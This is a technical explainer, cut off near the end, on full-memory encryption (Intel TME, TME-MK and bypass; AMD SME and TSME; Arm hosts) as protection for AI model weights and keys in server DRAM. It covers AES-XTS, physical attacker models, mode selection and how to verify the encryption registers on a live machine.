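# Full-memory encryption with Intel TME and AMD SME against physical attacks on DRAM

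## How memory encryption works and what it protects on an AI server

Full-memory encryption is a feature of server processors that encrypts everything the processor writes to main memory and decrypts it when the processor reads it back. Intel sells the feature as Total Memory Encryption (TME) and AMD as Secure Memory Encryption (SME), and neither requires changes to application software. The companies built it to close a gap left by disk encryption, which operators have long used. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) points out that data encrypted on disk then sits unencrypted in memory, where someone with access to the hardware can read it. On a server that runs a large AI model, that data includes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

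### From the core to the memory module

A computer's main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit in a cell as a small electric charge that leaks away unless the hardware keeps refreshing it. In a server, the DRAM chips usually sit on removable circuit boards called DIMMs, which plug into slots beside the processor and connect to it through wiring called the memory bus.

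When a program stores a number, it goes first into a cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip that holds data in 64-byte pieces called cache lines. When the cache has to make room, the changed line passes to the memory controller, the part of the chip that sends reads and writes to the DIMMs. The encryption engine in the controller encrypts the line, so only ciphertext crosses the bus and is stored in the DRAM cells. On a read, the engine decrypts the line before it enters the cache.

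Everything on the processor's side of the encryption engine is therefore plaintext. Intel's *Architecture Memory Encryption Technologies Specification* (2026) places the engine directly in the path to the external memory buses and leaves the caches unencrypted, so existing software and devices keep working. AMD uses the same layout. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that encryption on every cache access would be unacceptably slow, and that the design trusts the processor package anyway. They add that with SME, anyone who has software access to memory can decrypt it by reading it.

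Servers with two processors have another exposed link, the one between the processors. Each processor has its own DIMMs, and a core on one often needs data from the other's, which then crosses this link. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) describes a link that encrypts only the traffic of SGX, Intel's system of protected memory regions for single applications. All other requests cross it in plaintext. In that design, TME protects data on the wires to the DIMMs but not on the wires between the processors.

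### What an AI server keeps in host memory

GPUs do most of the computing on an AI server, and they have their own memory inside the GPU package (HBM), which TME and SME do not cover. But the weights usually pass through host memory, the DIMMs attached to the main processor. Software typically reads the weight files from a disk or the network into host memory, then copies them to the GPUs over the PCIe link. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 140 GB of data. The operating system also tends to keep recently read files in spare memory, called the file cache, so that the next load is faster. A complete copy of the model can therefore stay in the DIMMs long after the GPUs have received theirs, unless the loading software bypasses the cache or something else claims the space.

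Training can put far more data in host memory. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, and training software often adds a more precise copy of the weight. At four bytes each, these three values, called the optimizer state, take up 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for the same model. Operators who run short of GPU memory offload the optimizer state to the host. A thief who obtained it would also have the weights, at higher precision than the copy in use on the GPUs.

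A server that answers users' requests may offload its attention caches to DRAM. These caches hold intermediate results that a language model stores for each piece of text to avoid recomputing them. An attacker who read them would threaten the privacy of users' conversations more than the security of the model.

Memory encryption also protects keys. The operating system ordinarily keeps an encrypted disk's key in memory while the disk is in use, and network software does the same with the keys of its open connections. Intel's 2021 white paper *Intel Hardware Shield* lists customer credentials and encryption keys among the data that TME covers. For their size, keys are probably the most attractive target on the machine, because a 32-byte key may open a disk that holds every saved version of the model.

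### The AES-XTS formulas

AES, the underlying cipher, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. Each key defines a reversible mapping from blocks to blocks that nobody can predict without the key. If AES were used alone, equal blocks would produce equal ciphertext at any address, and a 4 KB page of zeros would appear as one value repeated 256 times. The AES-XTS mode prevents this by mixing the address into the encryption of each block.

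Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, write out the mode for disks, where the number of the disk sector plays the part of the address. With the physical address A of a cache line in its place, the formulas are:

```
T_j = E_K2(A) · α^j
C_j = E_K1(P_j ⊕ T_j) ⊕ T_j
```

P_j is the j-th 16-byte block of plaintext, counting from zero, and C_j is its ciphertext. E_K is AES encryption under the key K, and ⊕ is XOR, which gives 1 at each bit where two strings differ and 0 elsewhere. K1 is the key for the data, and K2 is the key for the address. The "tweak" T_j is a 16-byte value that depends on the location and K2 but not on the data. To decrypt, the engine runs AES backwards (D_K1) between the same two XORs: P_j = D_K1(C_j ⊕ T_j) ⊕ T_j.

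Multiplying by α gives a fresh tweak for each block without running AES again. Here α is the element x of the finite field with 2^128 elements, defined by the polynomial x^128 + x^7 + x^2 + x + 1. The hardware shifts the 128 bits one place to the left and, if a 1 drops off the end, XORs the result with hexadecimal 87. In Brož and Sedláček's numerical example, the first tweak begins with the byte 67 and ends with 95, and the bytes run from least to most significant. The top bit of 95 is 1, so a 1 drops off and the XOR applies. The first byte, 67, doubles to ce, and ce ⊕ 87 is 49, the first byte of their second tweak.

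Processors always handle memory in pieces of 64 bytes, as *SEVurity* (2020) notes, so a cache line divides exactly into four AES blocks:

| Block | Bytes of the line | Tweak |
|---|---|---|
| P_0 | 0–15 | E_K2(A) |
| P_1 | 16–31 | E_K2(A) · α |
| P_2 | 32–47 | E_K2(A) · α² |
| P_3 | 48–63 | E_K2(A) · α³ |

No partial block is left over, so the engine never needs ciphertext stealing, the part of XTS that handles incomplete blocks. Without it, XTS is close to XEX, an older construction that some AMD processors use instead. A processor may also feed the address into the tweak slightly differently. Neither difference affects the argument here.

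The amount of data encrypted is not a concern either. Two blocks in different places could by chance have the same value of P ⊕ T. An attacker who found such a pair and could overwrite one block could set the other to a value of their choice. Brož and Sedláček put the probability of such a pair at about 2^−40 for 256 TiB of data under one pair of keys, and an ordinary AI server has far less DRAM than that.

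### A worked example

In the table below, W and V are different pieces of data, and the key stays the same. The ciphertexts are invented, and the table shows only the first four bytes of each.

| Step | Event | Address | Ciphertext in DRAM | A read now returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Processor writes W | 1000 | 7c e1 04 9b | W |
| 2 | Processor writes W | 2000 | d2 38 5f 60 | W |
| 3 | Processor writes V | 1000 | 19 aa c7 3e | V |
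| 4 | Processor writes W | 1000 | 7c e1 04 9b | W |
| 5 | Attacker copies the line at 1000 to 2000 | 2000 | 7c e1 04 9b | Garbage |
| 6 | Attacker puts back the ciphertext from step 3 | 1000 | 19 aa c7 3e | V |

In steps 1 and 2, the tweak makes the same data at two addresses give unrelated ciphertexts. In step 4, W returns to address 1000 and encrypts to the same ciphertext as before. This is because the encryption is **deterministic**, meaning that the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Anyone recording the bus can tell that the line at 1000 has gone back to its earlier value, but not what that value is. Ciphertexts repeat this way only while the key stays the same, and both companies' processors normally generate a new key at each boot.

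Step 5 concerns **integrity**, the ability to detect that someone has altered stored data. The engine decrypts the copied line with the tweak for address 2000, but the line was encrypted with a different tweak, so the result is garbage. Intel's white paper counts this as protection against relocation attacks, and it partly is, because the attacker cannot choose what the processor will read. But the engine does not detect the change, and it passes the garbage to the program as if it were valid data.

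The same happens on a smaller scale if an attacker flips a single bit of ciphertext. The 16-byte block containing that bit decrypts to random bits. *FATCAT* (2026) describes the effect on Nvidia's Jetson Orin and Thor, small computers for robots and similar devices, which encrypt their DRAM with AES-XTS by default. If model weights are stored in bfloat16, a common two-byte format, one damaged block produces eight random weights. Bfloat16 covers a much wider range of values than trained weights occupy. About half of its bit patterns have a magnitude of 1 or more, and some are extremely large, so a random weight can swamp the legitimate ones around it. An attacker could ruin a model's output this way but would have little control over what the model produced instead.

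Step 6 is more troubling because the program carries on with stale data and no sign of an error. V was once a valid value for address 1000, so its old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. **Freshness** is the ability to tell the latest value from an old one that was once valid. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory without freshness to a locked notebook that has no page numbers or dates.

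*YAVIN* (2026) states, in discussing TME and SME, that AES-XTS provides neither integrity nor freshness. The mode's designers left these out deliberately. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010), in which the US standards agency NIST approved the mode, explains that they wanted ciphertext exactly as long as the plaintext. That leaves no room for an authentication tag, the extra data needed to check that nobody has changed a block.

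Protecting freshness adds still more overhead, because the processor has to keep a record of the latest state where an attacker cannot roll it back. Intel's original SGX did this with a tree of counters in memory, with the top level on the chip. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the tree for large servers because of its effect on memory bandwidth. Each added level protected eight times as much memory, but the processor had to use bandwidth to fetch the levels from DRAM. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change took encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. With TME, the owner cannot turn on integrity checking either. Intel's specification defines variants of AES-XTS with an integrity check, but trying to select one for TME causes a fault.

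### Three kinds of physical attacker

How much these omissions matter depends on what the attacker can do to the machine.

TME and SME are strongest against an attacker who **takes the modules away** and so gets only one snapshot. This includes the cold-boot attack, in which the attacker chills the DIMMs so that they hold their charge longer, then reads them after a reset or in another machine. The attacker can't exploit the encryption's determinism, because a snapshot contains only one ciphertext per address, or its lack of integrity protection, because the data never returns to the running server. They must break AES or find the key. This closely resembles the stolen-disk scenario that, according to Brož and Sedláček, people usually have in mind when they judge this type of encryption.

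Someone who **listens on the memory bus** can see the ciphertext at each address change over time. They usually use an interposer, a circuit board that fits between a DIMM and its slot. The vendors' engineers disagree about how well encryption protects against this. Kaplan and colleagues promise "strong protection" against snooping on the DRAM interface, while Johnson and colleagues concede that Intel's scheme holds only against an adversary who sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. The second account is better, because Chuang and colleagues built an interposer for under $1,000, recorded traffic to current DDR5 memory, and used repeated ciphertexts to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes the method as a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext. It suits data that takes few distinct values and would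 be of little use against blocks of eight varied weights. Dworkin had warned in his recommendation that the encryption mode, XTS-AES, was not designed for data in transit, which includes data on a memory bus. In September 2026 NIST released a draft revision, announced in *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026), that among other things clarifies the approved scope of use.

Someone who **alters the traffic** can carry out steps 5 and 6 of the example on a live machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues did this with a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that drops chosen writes so that the old contents remain. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an earlier device, Battering RAM, which makes two addresses lead to the same physical location in DRAM.

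AMD and Intel both treat interposers as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigation. Those statements concern confidential computing, which is meant to keep a workload secret even from the host's operator, and the interposer attacks also targeted confidential computing. Chuang and colleagues modified the host's operating system to steer the data they wanted onto the one memory channel they could observe. On a server with plain TME or SME, an attacker with that much control of the software would not need an interposer, because the memory controller would already return plaintext. An interposer would be useful there to an intruder who can reach the hardware but cannot log in, and that intruder has a harder job than the researchers had.

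## Choosing an encryption mode on Intel and AMD processors

Intel and AMD each offer several modes of memory encryption, all using the same engine in the memory controller. The modes differ in how much memory they encrypt, how many keys they use, and whether encryption is controlled by the operating system or by the firmware (often called BIOS), the motherboard software that sets up the machine before the operating system starts. For a server that holds model weights, the main thing to avoid is a mode that leaves ordinary memory in plaintext. An Intel machine can be in such a mode even when its settings show encryption as on.

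### One key or many on Intel

Basic TME encrypts all memory with one key. Intel has offered it on servers since the 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors, code-named Ice Lake. The firmware turns it on early in boot, picks a key size that the processor supports, and locks the setting until the next processor reset.

Intel's specification allows two exceptions to full-memory encryption. The first is a single range of addresses that the firmware can leave in plaintext. Intel intends this range for memory that the operating system never uses but does not restrict it to that. The second is memory behind an external controller, such as an expansion card on a CXL link (a relative of PCIe for attaching extra memory), which the processor may not be able to encrypt. The firmware gives the operating system a memory map that flags the regions the processor can encrypt. Anyone who buys CXL memory to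 hold offloaded optimizer state should check that flag first.

TME-MK, the multi-key extension, lets software choose a key for each page of memory, usually 4 KB. The operating system's page tables translate the addresses that programs use into physical addresses. With TME-MK, the operating system also writes a key number, the **KeyID**, into the top bits of the physical address in a page's entry. The KeyID travels with the address through the caches to the memory controller. There the encryption engine looks up the key in an internal table that software cannot read, and uses it to encrypt or decrypt the cache line. The DIMMs receive the address without the KeyID.

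The specification allows up to 15 bits for the KeyID, enough for 32,767 keys besides the one for KeyID 0, though a processor may support far fewer. These bits are taken from the physical address. If a processor with 52-bit physical addresses uses 8 bits for the KeyID, it has 255 extra keys and 44 bits left, enough to address 16 TiB of memory.

Every page uses the TME key, KeyID 0, unless software assigns that page another KeyID. A server with TME-MK enabled but no software that supports it therefore behaves exactly like a server with TME.

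Intel expects a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to give each VM its own key. If a bug then maps one VM's page into another, the second VM reads garbage. This protects against accidents but not against the hypervisor itself. Intel's specification explains how a hypervisor can read a guest's memory in the clear by putting the guest's KeyID into its own page tables. Extra keys also don't help against someone who steals the memory modules, because the thief would have to break AES even if all the memory were encrypted under one key.

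They also make the software harder to get right. The processor treats the same page under two KeyIDs as two unrelated addresses and does not keep their cached copies consistent. Software has to flush a page from the caches before changing its KeyID, and a mistake corrupts data. A server without VMs has little reason to use them. The main exception is a server with non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. TME-MK lets software supply its own key and load it again after a reboot, so the data can still be decrypted.

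### Why TME bypass exists, and when it defeats the purpose

Intel added the TME bypass setting to the specification in 2021. The encryption engine stays on, but any access with KeyID 0 skips it, so only pages with another KeyID reach the DIMMs as ciphertext.

Bypass exists because of Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which run **confidential VMs**, virtual machines whose memory the host's own software cannot read. TDX depends on the multi-key hardware, so an operator must switch the engine on to offer confidential VMs. Without bypass, the hypervisor and all the ordinary VMs on the machine would also wait for decryption whenever they read from DRAM. In Intel's performance tests of TDX on 4th-generation Xeon processors, with TME, TME-MK, TDX and bypass all on, ordinary VMs ran about as fast as on a machine with encryption off.

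This tradeoff can be sensible for a cloud company, because customers who want encrypted memory can rent a confidential VM, but it isn't necessary. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* describes TME as always on for its rented servers with 3rd- and 4th-generation Xeon processors, and SME as always on for the equivalent AMD machines.

On a server that runs its workload directly on the host, bypass removes the protection altogether, because every page has KeyID 0 unless the operating system has been specially written to assign others. The weights, the file cache and the disk keys all sit in the DIMMs as plaintext, where a thief could read them. This is easy to miss because the setting for the encryption hardware still reads as enabled. Intel tells software to check the bypass bit as well, and the next section explains how to read both on a live machine.

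Bypass can also expose a confidential VM's data. Such a VM normally exchanges data with disks and network cards through buffers that it shares with the host, and Intel's specification suggests KeyID 0 for such memory. These buffers are plaintext in DRAM when bypass is on, so weights loaded from disk through them are readable there unless software has already encrypted them. With bypass off, the buffers are at least encrypted with the TME key.

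### SME and TSME on AMD

AMD's basic scheme, SME, resembles a one-bit KeyID. One bit of the physical address, the **C-bit**, determines whether an access goes through the encryption engine (1) or bypasses it (0). Kaplan and colleagues put the C-bit at bit 47, but according to the Linux kernel's documentation, software should query the processor for the position instead of assuming it. If the C-bit is bit 47, an operating system that encrypts everything can treat its DRAM as starting at 128 TiB.

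To encrypt all memory this way, the operating system must set the C-bit for every page, including the pages that hold the page tables. Page tables form a hierarchy, and the bit in each entry covers only the table or page that the entry points to, so omitting it at a lower level leaves part of the hierarchy in plaintext. The firmware must also enable the feature before Linux can turn it on. Because the C-bit can reduce the range of available physical addresses, the firmware first checks that the machine can work with the smaller range.

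Devices complicate SME further. GPUs, network cards and disks read and write host memory directly, without involving the processor's cores (direct memory access, or DMA), and they must set the C-bit in the address to reach an encrypted page. Kaplan and colleagues note that some older 32-bit devices can't do this. Neither can any device with fewer than 48 address bits when the C-bit is bit 47. The usual solution is the IOMMU, which translates the addresses devices use and can add the C-bit for them, but this doesn't work if the operator has turned off the IOMMU's translation to speed up GPU traffic.

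With Transparent SME (TSME), the firmware turns on encryption and the engine encrypts all memory regardless of the C-bit. The operating system needs no support for it, and devices use their normal addresses. TSME also stays on after events that could silently disable SME, such as reinstalling the operating system or changing the boot options.

Linux's documentation describes this behavior as SME that the firmware has "enabled and activated". A document that lists SME may therefore mean either form, and an operator should ask which.

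### Encrypting only some pages

SME also allows an operating system to encrypt only some pages. Kaplan and colleagues give two reasons to do so: unencrypted pages generally avoid the encryption engine's delay, and a hypervisor could mark only its guests' memory as encrypted, which they say would stop a rogue administrator from inspecting a guest, even with memory-scanning tools.

The second reason is weak. A scanning tool that reads a page without the C-bit gets ciphertext, but an administrator who can load code into the host's kernel can map the same page with the C-bit set, and the engine will decrypt it.

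The remaining reason to encrypt only part of memory is speed, but partial encryption is a poor way to gain speed on an AI server. The weights and optimizer state are sensitive and likely to fill most of the memory in use, so few pages could be left unencrypted to save time. The operator would also have to find every copy of the sensitive data, including those in the file cache and in the buffers that feed the GPUs. Leaving the page with the disk key unencrypted could be as bad as leaving the weights unencrypted.

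Intel's hardware can do the same thing if the operator combines bypass with a non-zero KeyID on chosen pages. The same objections apply.

### Key sizes by generation

AMD publishes the history of its ciphers in an overview of Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), its technology for encrypted VMs. The last column below shows the number of keys available for VMs. SME and TSME use a single separate key.

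| EPYC generation | Cipher and key size | Keys for VMs |
|---|---|---|
| 7001 (Naples) | AES-XEX, 128-bit | 15 |
| 7002 (Rome) | AES-XEX, 128-bit | 509 |
| 7003 (Milan) | AES-XEX, 128-bit | No change listed |
| 8004 and 9004 (the 9004 is Genoa) | AES-XTS, 256-bit | 1,006 |
| 9005 (Turin) | AES-XTS, 256-bit | No change listed |

SME also moved to 256-bit keys with the 4th generation of EPYC processors (8004 and 9004), according to Phoronix's *AMD Secure Memory Encryption "SME" Performance With 4th Gen EPYC Genoa*. Kaplan and colleagues' white paper gives 128 bits because it dates from 2021, before those processors. According to Asad and colleagues, the owner of a VM under SEV-SNP, the current form of SEV, can require 256-bit AES-XTS by setting a bit in the VM's launch policy. If the bit is clear, the VM accepts either key size.

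The same generation added encryption of CXL-attached memory. AMD also lists up to 63 "Multi Host Keys" for these processors. Judging by the name, these may be a counterpart to TME-MK.

Intel's specification has covered both 128-bit and 256-bit keys since 2021 but does not assign them to processor generations. Each processor reports which key sizes it supports, and the firmware selects one of them for TME.

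Key size should rarely decide a purchase. A trillion machines, each testing a trillion keys per second, would need about ten million years to try every 128-bit key. A 256-bit key adds margin against future quantum computers, which could in principle search much faster, and some security rules require it. The longer key doesn't prevent the repeated ciphertexts that help someone listening on the memory bus. Key size alone is not a good reason to replace Milan servers, but an operator buying new machines may as well get the longer key.

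### A key for each virtual machine

TDX and SEV-SNP use the same engines as TME-MK and SME, with a separate key for each confidential VM. They also prevent the hypervisor from using those keys.

On Intel, the firmware sets aside some of the KeyIDs for TDX. Intel's specification gives the example of a processor with 52-bit addresses and 4 bits of KeyID, 3 of them reserved for TDX. The 16 KeyIDs then divide as follows:

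| KeyID | Use |
|---|---|
| 0 | The TME key, or plaintext if bypass is on |
| 1 | TME-MK, assigned by the hypervisor or operating system |
| 2–15 | TDX, for confidential VMs |

To use KeyID 5, a hypervisor has to set one of the top three address bits. The processor rejects those bits unless it is in a mode reserved for Intel's TDX software, so the hypervisor can't read a guest's memory the way it can under plain TME-MK.

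*Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes a further check. Each 64-byte line has an ownership bit that records whether a confidential VM wrote it. If the host uses one of its own KeyIDs to read a line that a confidential VM wrote, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. The host can still overwrite the line, but the VM's next read then produces an error rather than false data. Some processors can add a cryptographic integrity check, which a later section covers.

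On AMD processors, the hardware tags every memory access by a VM with that VM's number, which the memory controller uses to pick the key. A separate security processor on the chip generates the keys, and the hypervisor never sees them. The first version of SEV kept a hypervisor from reading a guest's memory but not from swapping its pages or restoring old copies of them. SEV-SNP addresses this with the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each 4 KB page and the address the page should have in that owner's memory. A mismatch stops the access. The table needs 16 bytes per page, or 8 GB on a server with 2 TB of memory. A newer feature, ciphertext hiding, stops the host from reading a guest's ciphertext. An AMD brief lists it for the EPYC 9005 generation.

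Both technologies also provide **attestation**, a hardware-signed statement of what software a VM started with. The owner of the weights can wait for a valid statement before sending the VM the decryption key.

These additions target hostile software and do little against an attacker with physical access to the DIMMs. Intel's paper claims that TDX fully protects confidentiality and integrity against software attacks and prevents software from replaying old data. Against physical attacks, it claims no replay protection and only partial confidentiality, with the same weakness as TME to anyone who can see the ciphertext change. The main physical gain on Intel is on the link between two processors, where Intel's performance study describes memory traffic as encrypted when SGX and TDX are enabled.

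An operator who chooses confidential VMs still has to choose a mode for the rest of memory, because a VM's key covers only its private pages. The hypervisor's own memory and the shared buffers need TME without bypass on Intel, and SME or TSME on AMD. Linux's documentation states only that shared memory "may be" encrypted with the hypervisor's key, which is the SME key if SME is in use.

### Host processors built on Arm

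Many current AI servers use Arm host processors instead of Intel or AMD ones, so they have neither TME nor SME. The makers of these processors vary in how much they disclose in their documents.

AWS gives the clearest account. Its own Graviton processors have had always-on memory encryption since Graviton2. AWS states that the host generates the keys, that they never leave it, and that a reboot or power-down destroys them. The customer has nothing to configure. AWS's page gives the cipher and key size for its encrypted disks but not for Graviton's memory encryption.

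NVIDIA lists "full memory encryption" among the Armv9 features implemented by its Grace processor, which is paired with GPUs in systems such as the GB200. A given server may not have the feature enabled, so an operator should ask the server's maker which cipher and key size it uses and whether the firmware enables it by default. Customers who rent GB200 systems from AWS can't assume that memory is encrypted either, because AWS's list of instances with memory encryption includes only those with Graviton, Intel and AMD processors.

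Vera, the successor to Grace, adds confidential VMs. According to NVIDIA's July 2026 description, it uses Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) with a key for each VM and encrypts the links between processors and GPUs. Tom's Hardware confirms that Grace lacks CCA. Vera is therefore closer to TDX or SEV-SNP than to TSME. Per-VM keys do not establish whether Vera encrypts memory on a server that runs no VMs, so a buyer planning such a server should ask the same questions as for Grace.

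The answer matters more for Vera because its memory is easier to remove. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, which closely follows NVIDIA's white paper, explains that low-power memory of this type is usually soldered in place, but Vera uses removable modules. This lets a technician replace a failed module without replacing the board, but it also makes modules just as easy to steal. Each Vera processor holds up to 1.5 TB of memory, enough for the optimizer state of a 70-billion-weight model.

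### An eight-GPU server without virtual machines

Suppose a company trains and runs its own models on servers with two host processors, 2 TB of DRAM and eight GPUs. It runs Linux directly on the hardware. It trusts its software and administrators but worries that someone at the data center could steal memory modules or a whole server.

On Intel processors, the company should turn on TME with bypass off, choose the 256-bit key if the processor offers one, and leave TDX off. It has no VMs to separate, so it can ignore TME-MK. If the firmware enables TME-MK anyway, nothing changes, because Linux will leave its pages on KeyID 0. With these settings, the file cache, the offloaded optimizer state and the disk keys reach the DIMMs as ciphertext.

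An administrator is most likely to leave memory unencrypted by mistake when a server arrives configured for confidential VMs, with the settings Intel used in its own tests. If the administrator sees TME enabled in the firmware menu and installs Linux without changing the settings, all 2 TB of memory will be in plaintext. Correcting the setting requires a restart because the firmware locks it at each boot.

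If the processors are AMD's, TSME is the better choice. SME would give the company the same protection against theft and no added benefit, and it would work only while every future Linux installation keeps it enabled and every device can handle the C-bit. TSME with a 128-bit key on an older Milan server is fine too.

If the company moves its weights to a data center whose staff also administer the host software, those staff can read memory through the processor. The company would then need TDX or SEV-SNP, along with GPUs that support confidential computing, and should keep TME or TSME on as well.

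| Mode | Who controls it | What is encrypted | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TME, bypass off | Firmware | All memory the processor can encrypt, except any exclusion range | Default for Intel servers |
| TME-MK, bypass off | Firmware reserves KeyIDs; hypervisor or operating system assigns them | Same as TME, with separate keys for chosen pages | Several VMs under a trusted hypervisor |
| TME bypass | Firmware | Only pages with an encrypting KeyID other than 0 | Hosts where only confidential VMs hold valuable data |
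| TSME | Firmware | All memory, with one key | Default for AMD servers |
| SME on all pages | Firmware permits it; operating system sets the C-bit | Every page the operating system marks | AMD servers whose firmware has no TSME setting |
| SME on selected pages | Operating system or hypervisor | Marked pages only | Rarely; when the sensitive data is small and easy to locate |
| TDX or SEV-SNP | Firmware and hypervisor enable it; the VM chooses what to share | Each VM's private memory, with its own key | When the host's software or administrators are not trusted |
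| AWS Graviton2 and later | AWS | Instance memory, always | No choice to make |
| NVIDIA Grace | Ask the server's maker | Full memory encryption is a listed feature | After confirming that it is on |
| NVIDIA Vera with Arm CCA | Ask the server's maker | Confidential VMs, with a key for each | When the host is not trusted; ask about memory outside VMs |

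## Switching it on and checking that it works

The firmware turns on TME or TSME before the operating system starts, so the operator mostly just has to change a menu setting and restart. Confirming that the setting took effect needs more care. In 2026, the owner of an AMD desktop processor found that the firmware menu still showed TSME as enabled after an update had disabled it.

### The procedure

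1. **Check processor support.** The CPUID instruction returns a processor's list of features. On Intel, TME is bit 13 of the value that leaf 7 returns in ECX. On AMD, SME is bit 0 of the value that leaf 0x8000001f returns in EAX.
2. **Set the firmware option.** On Intel, enable Total Memory Encryption and disable TME bypass, which is often a separate menu item. On AMD, enable TSME, usually among the memory controller's security options.
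3. **Save and restart.** Neither setting can take effect on a running system.
4. **Read the state back from the hardware,** on every processor in the server.
5. **Repeat step 4 after every firmware update.** A replaced motherboard or a reset to factory settings calls for the same check.

Steps 1 and 4 have to run on the physical machine. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor controls what these reads return, so a customer renting one has to trust the provider's claim that encryption is on.

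### Decoding Intel's register 982H

Intel's processors report the state of TME in a model-specific register (MSR), a control register that only privileged software can read. On Linux, the `msr-tools` package reads it with two commands:

```
sudo modprobe msr
sudo rdmsr -a 0x982
```

The `-a` option prints one value for each logical processor, which covers both chips in a two-processor server. The values are hexadecimal, without the 0x prefix. Intel defines the fields as follows:

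| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Locked until the next processor reset |
| 1 | Encryption engine on |
| 2 | 0 = new key made at this boot; 1 = old key restored after standby |
| 3 | Save the key for standby |
| 7:4 | Cipher for the TME key: 0 = 128-bit AES-XTS, 2 = 256-bit AES-XTS |
| 31 | Bypass: accesses with KeyID 0 skip encryption |
| 35:32 | Number of address bits given to KeyIDs |
| 39:36 | How many of those bits belong to TDX |
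| 63:48 | Ciphers that software may choose for other KeyIDs |

For example, the value 0x23 is 0010 0011 in binary. The last two bits are both 1, so the register is locked and the engine is on. The upper four bits hold 2, the code for 256-bit AES-XTS. Bit 31 is 0, so ordinary memory is encrypted.

| Value read | State of ordinary memory |
|---|---|
| 0x0 | Plaintext; the hardware may have failed to generate a key |
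| 0x1 | Plaintext; the firmware locked the register with encryption off |
| 0x3 | Encrypted with a 128-bit key |
| 0x7 | Encrypted with a 128-bit key restored after standby |
| 0x23 | Encrypted with a 256-bit key |
| 0x80000003 | Plaintext; the engine is on but bypassed |
| 0x4003400000023 | Encrypted with a 256-bit key; TME-MK and TDX also configured |
| 0x4003480000023 | Plaintext; otherwise the same as the row above |

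The last two rows use the earlier example of a processor with four KeyID bits, three of them for TDX. The two values differ only in the eighth digit from the right, which is 8 if bypass is on and 0 if it is off. A script can test everything essential at once by masking the value with 0x80000003 and requiring the result to be 3. An operator could run that test at every boot and, if the test fails, refuse to unlock the disk that holds the weights.

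Intel's *Enable Total Memory Encryption (TME)*, a short guide for one of its edge-computing products, checks bit 1 of register 982H but does not mention bit 31, so a server with encryption bypassed would pass this check. The guide's support test is also wrong for plain TME. It treats any non-zero value in bits 35:32 of register 981H as support, but Intel's specification defines those bits as the number of KeyID bits available for TME-MK. A processor that has TME without the multi-key extension returns zero there and would fail this test. The correct test is the CPUID bit in step 1. Once that bit confirms that register 981H exists, bits 0 and 2 of the register show whether the processor offers 128-bit and 256-bit AES-XTS, and bit 31 shows whether it supports bypass.

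The guide's alternative check is to search the kernel log with `dmesg | grep -i tme`. This is convenient for finding machines where the firmware never enabled TME, but it does not rule out bypass, because a message that TME is enabled may reflect only the lock and enable bits.

All these readings show how the hardware is configured, but they don't show what is stored in the DIMMs. Ordinary software can't check that, because the engine decrypts the data it reads. With TME-MK, someone able to write kernel code can check, because Intel's specification lets software set a KeyID to "do not encrypt". If the kernel writes a known pattern to a page through KeyID 0, flushes the caches and reads the page through the unencrypted KeyID, it should get ciphertext. If it gets the pattern back, the page is in DRAM as plaintext. Few operators need this test, but a company about to buy several hundred servers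 could reasonably run it once on a sample machine.

### Memory that TME leaves out

A server can pass the test on register 982H and still have some plaintext in memory. The first thing to check is the exclusion range, the one block of addresses that the firmware may exempt from encryption. Register 983H holds the range's mask, and register 984H holds its base address. If bit 11 of the mask register is 0, there is no exclusion range. If it is 1, the lowest mask bit set at or above bit 12 gives the size of the range.

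Suppose a server with 52-bit addresses returns these values:

```
983H: 0x000FFFFFF0000800
984H: 0x0000000080000000
```

The 8 near the end of the first value is bit 11, so the range is active. The lowest mask bit above it is bit 28, so the range is 2^28 bytes, or 256 MiB, starting at 2 GiB. A range of that size could well be memory reserved by the firmware. With a mask of 0x000FFF0000000800 and a base of 0x0000010000000000, the range would be 1 TiB, half the memory of the eight-GPU server in the previous section, and register 982H would still hold the same value.

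The operator can compare the exclusion range with `/proc/iomem`, where Linux lists the addresses it uses as ordinary memory. If the range overlaps any of those addresses, programs' data could be stored there in plaintext. The exclusion applies only to KeyID 0, so pages under other KeyIDs stay encrypted even inside the range. The firmware has to set the range before it locks register 982H, so correcting it takes another restart.

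Intel warns that the TME registers do not necessarily describe the capabilities of external memory controllers, such as those connected over CXL or UPI (the link between Intel processors), so memory behind them needs a separate check. The firmware's memory map marks encryptable regions with the flag EFI_MEMORY_CPU_CRYPTO, introduced in version 2.8 of the UEFI standard. Linux prints this map during boot with `efi=debug` on the kernel's command line, and recent versions abbreviate the flag as "CC".

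The flag shows only that the processor can encrypt a region, so a region can carry it while TME is off or bypassed. A missing flag can mean either that the processor has no memory encryption or that it cannot encrypt that particular region. On a server that has passed the register test, the operator should treat a CXL region without the flag as plaintext unless the memory device has its own encryption.

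### Telling SME from TSME on AMD

The usual mistake on AMD is to treat evidence of SME as evidence of TSME. Linux's documentation describes three states of SME. It is *supported* if the processor has the feature, *enabled* if the firmware has also set bit 23 of register 0xC0010010, and *active* if the kernel is setting the C-bit in its page tables. SME that is enabled but not active encrypts nothing. An operator can ask the kernel to activate it by adding `mem_encrypt=on` to the kernel command line, but the option has no effect if the firmware left bit 23 clear, because Linux will not set that bit itself.

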